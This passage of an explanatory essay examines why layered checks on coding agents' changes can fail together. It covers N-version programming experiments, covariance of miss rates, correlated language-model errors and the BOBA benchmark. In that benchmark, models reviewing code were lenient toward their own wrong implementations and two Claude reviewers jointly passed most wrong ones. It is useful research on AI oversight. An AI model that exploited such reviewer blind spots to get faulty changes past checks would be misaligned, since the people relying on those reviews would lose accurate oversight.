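The share for agents also fell over time, which the researchers suggest could reflect better models or more experienced reviewers. A simpler possible explanation is that users had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests before data collection ended on 20 November 2025. This shorter window affects the trend more than the comparison between agents and people, because both groups' pull requests come from the same periods.

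SZZ can wrongly identify a commit that only reformatted a line as the source of a bug. It also can't trace a fix that only adds lines, since there is no earlier edit to find, so it would miss many bugs caused by forgotten code, such as a missing limit on the fee. The keyword search also picks up commits that only fix typos in the documentation.

The two studies count different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the odds ratio of 1.62. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes made in a separate pull request within 30 days, and they checked what each one repaired. SZZ can trace bugs through any later commit and has no such check. The SZZ study also covers only Python, includes less popular projects and continues for almost five months longer. Its groups are better matched, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have better evidence that each repair concerned the original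 change. Neither study rules out a modest difference in either direction for the agents of 2025.

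## When several layers miss the same change

Most of the layers described so far catch at least some wrong changes. A project with several mediocre checks could therefore be fairly safe, as long as the checks don't tend to miss the same changes. If they miss different ones, few wrong changes should get past all of them.

A joint miss is a wrong change that every layer in a pipeline accepts. In the refund function, the agent's own test, the type checker, a contract that matches by type, a loose specification and a reviewer who reads only the diff can all accept a refund of 90, because none of them accounts for the fact that the shop counts in cents.

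### The joint miss rate

Suppose layer A misses wrong change $i$ with probability $a_i$, and layer B misses it with probability $b_i$. If neither layer's result affects the other's on a given change, both miss it with probability $a_i b_i$. Averaging over all the wrong changes that authors submit gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a_i b_i] = E[a_i]\,E[b_i] + \operatorname{Cov}(a_i, b_i),$$

where $E$ is the average. The product $E[a_i]\,E[b_i]$ is what people get when they simply multiply the two miss rates. The covariance is positive if the changes that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss, and negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

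Two layers that each miss 20 percent of wrong changes can therefore have very different joint miss rates:

| How the misses fall | Product | Covariance | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| Each layer misses 80% of the same hard quarter and nothing else | 4% | +12 points | 16% |
| Each layer misses 80% of a different quarter and nothing else | 4% | −4 points | 0% |
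| Both layers miss exactly the same changes | 4% | +16 points | 20% |

When both layers are weak on the same quarter of wrong changes, 160 of 1,000 wrong changes get past both. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce this to 128. If the three layers missed changes independently, 8 would get through.

Layers can also affect each other. A reviewer who knows the tests passed may read less carefully, so both layers would miss the same change more often than the formula predicts.

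### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before coding agents, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

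Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, because the common ones reflect difficult parts of the problem or typical misconceptions. If so, a pipeline that adds layers one after another could keep missing the same common mistakes.

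Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and some of his former students objected to the experiment. They said the students in it had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs written with a method close to the critics' own. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.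 The NASA study is the best part of the reply because it tests the objection that a better process would have changed the result. It doesn't establish how strong the dependence would be in professional work, and the 1986 paper limits its conclusion to the one program it studied.

Extra versions can still improve reliability. In the experiment, majority votes among three of the student programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). However, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

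### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that doesn't require programmers to communicate or copy from each other. Some inputs are simply harder to handle. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program for the task fails on input $x$. For two programs written separately,

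$$P(\text{both fail}) = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

This is the joint miss formula when each input is as difficult for one program as for the other, which turns the covariance into a variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

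Two programs can fail on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity*, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003 percent of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37 percent.

The same reasoning applies to repeating a check, such as having the same model review every change twice. On average, the second review will catch no more of the problems the first one missed than it would if the two reviews were independent, and probably fewer.

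*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model by letting teams use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulties, and the covariance between the methods' difficulties can be negative. When it is, joint failures are rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. However, according to the 2001 review, there is no way to justify assuming a negative covariance between program versions in a real project.

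A negative covariance is more plausible for checks that work differently. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from an experiment on railway signalling. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Of those included in the analysis, 27 read the code and 36 tested it. The researchers calculated the joint miss rates from the share of each group that missed each fault:

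| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By one code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| By one tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| By two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| By two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| By a reader and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| By a reader and a tester, from the data | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In both programs, a reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers. In Program 2, they also missed fewer than they would have if their misses were independent. One fault in that program escaped 94 percent of the testers but only 15 percent of the readers, while readers missed several others more often than testers did. Sixteen planted faults are too few for a general estimate of this benefit.

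If a new check misses far more faults than the old one, running the old one twice may catch more than running both. Littlewood and colleagues prove that mixing two methods is always better if repeating one would work as well as repeating the other. Mixing can also be better when that condition doesn't hold. In both railway programs, two readers missed fewer faults than two testers, but a reader and a tester together missed fewer than either pair.

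### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with extra versions again. Whether the extra versions help depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

Outside programming, different language models' errors are often very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate overall or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right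 on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier work. Forecasters' errors also correlate whenever an event surprises everyone, and code review has no clear equivalent to such events.

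In the BOBA benchmark, ten models attempted 280 chains of 20 coding requests. On first attempts, there were 44 chains that every model failed and 46 that every model completed. If the models had failed independently, each at its own rate, Cuadron and Gupta would have expected 0.2 and 0.3 such chains, respectively. When two models failed the same chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent expected by chance.

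### Hard requests and shared blind spots

These figures do not show that the models would make the same mistakes as reviewers. Some requests are harder than others, and some of the hidden tests may be unfair. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, this would make models fail on the same requests even if they had nothing else in common.

Writing and reviewing code are also different tasks, so a model might forget an old feature while writing a change but notice the same omission in another model's patch. Two models that struggle to write different features could still accept the same convincing but wrong code. To measure a shared blind spot, researchers have to give several reviewers the same wrong changes, count how often they all accept one, and compare that count with the count expected from the difficulty of the changes.

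The BOBA review experiment comes closer, because every model reviewed the same implementations. The GPT models were lenient towards their own wrong code, which was the clearest sign of a blind spot shared by author and reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a weaker effect, accepting 91 percent of its own wrong implementations and 75 percent of other models'. For four of the ten models, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Shared misreadings could explain part of the pattern, but the GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code, so they may just prefer code like theirs.

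A reviewer from another model therefore looks like the better choice, but it helps little if both reviewers are lenient. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0 percent of all the wrong implementations and Claude Opus 5 88.9 percent, so at least 65.9 percent must have passed both reviews.

There is less evidence on code and tests written by the same model. Tests written from faulty code can copy its mistakes, so Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write tests from the request alone. Depending on the model, these tests rejected 13 to 84 percent of wrong implementations but accepted the correct human one in only 30 to 56 percent of cases. The 13 to 84 percent range is based on only 7 to 20 projects per model. The tests were clearly unreliable, but the data can't show how often a model misread the request the same way in both its code and its tests.

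### Information from outside the change

The most useful new layer is one that uses information the other layers lack. Projects have several sources of such information, each with its own drawbacks and gaps.

**Requirements written before the code** can't copy a mistake from it. Someone in the shop's accounts department could write down that a payment of 10,000 cents with a fee of 10 percent gives a refund of 9,000 cents. Writing such examples takes time from someone who knows the business, and somebody has to keep them up to date. They can still leave out a detail, and Knight and Leveson argue that people who write test data are likely to make the same common errors as the programmers.

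**The previous version** of the code can reveal regressions, as in Meta's catching tests. It already exists, so the main work is separating mistakes from intended changes. It can't reveal faults in new features or faults it already contains.

**Property-based testing** replaces individual expected values with a rule that should hold for every valid input. A tool generates many random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the refund function, one rule is that a fee of zero returns the whole payment. The agent's version breaks this rule because it returns 100 cents for a payment of 10,000. It would pass a weaker rule, that the refund is never more than the payment.

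The main cost is finding good rules and describing valid inputs. A rule can be wrong or too weak, just like a formal specification, and random inputs can miss rare faults. In the 1986 experiment, one fault survived the 200 acceptance tests and then caused only 607 failures in a million runs. The chance that 200 random inputs all miss such a fault is

$$(1 - 0.000607)^{200} \approx 89\%.$$

Triggering it with 99 percent probability would take about 7,600 inputs. That is easy for a small function but takes a lot of computing time if every test has to start a large system.

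**Staged release** tests the change on real customers. The shop sends perhaps 1 percent of refunds through the new version, monitors the results and returns to the old version if something looks wrong. This can reveal problems with live data and other services that no test environment reproduces. But the shop has to run two versions side by side, and some customers will experience the faults.

The unit mistake affects almost every refund, so a monitor that compares average refund amounts would detect it quickly, but one that counts only crashes would miss it. Rare faults take much longer to find. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, 99 percent confidence that a program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and sends 1 percent of them through the new version, reaching that number would take more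 than six years. If it sends every refund through the new version, it would still take 23 days.

The same review recommends treating a program as new after each fix, since any fix can introduce another fault. If agents merge several changes to the refund service every day, no version will run long enough to provide this much evidence. Rollback restores the old code, but it can't recover a payment that has already gone out twice or repair records the new version has overwritten.
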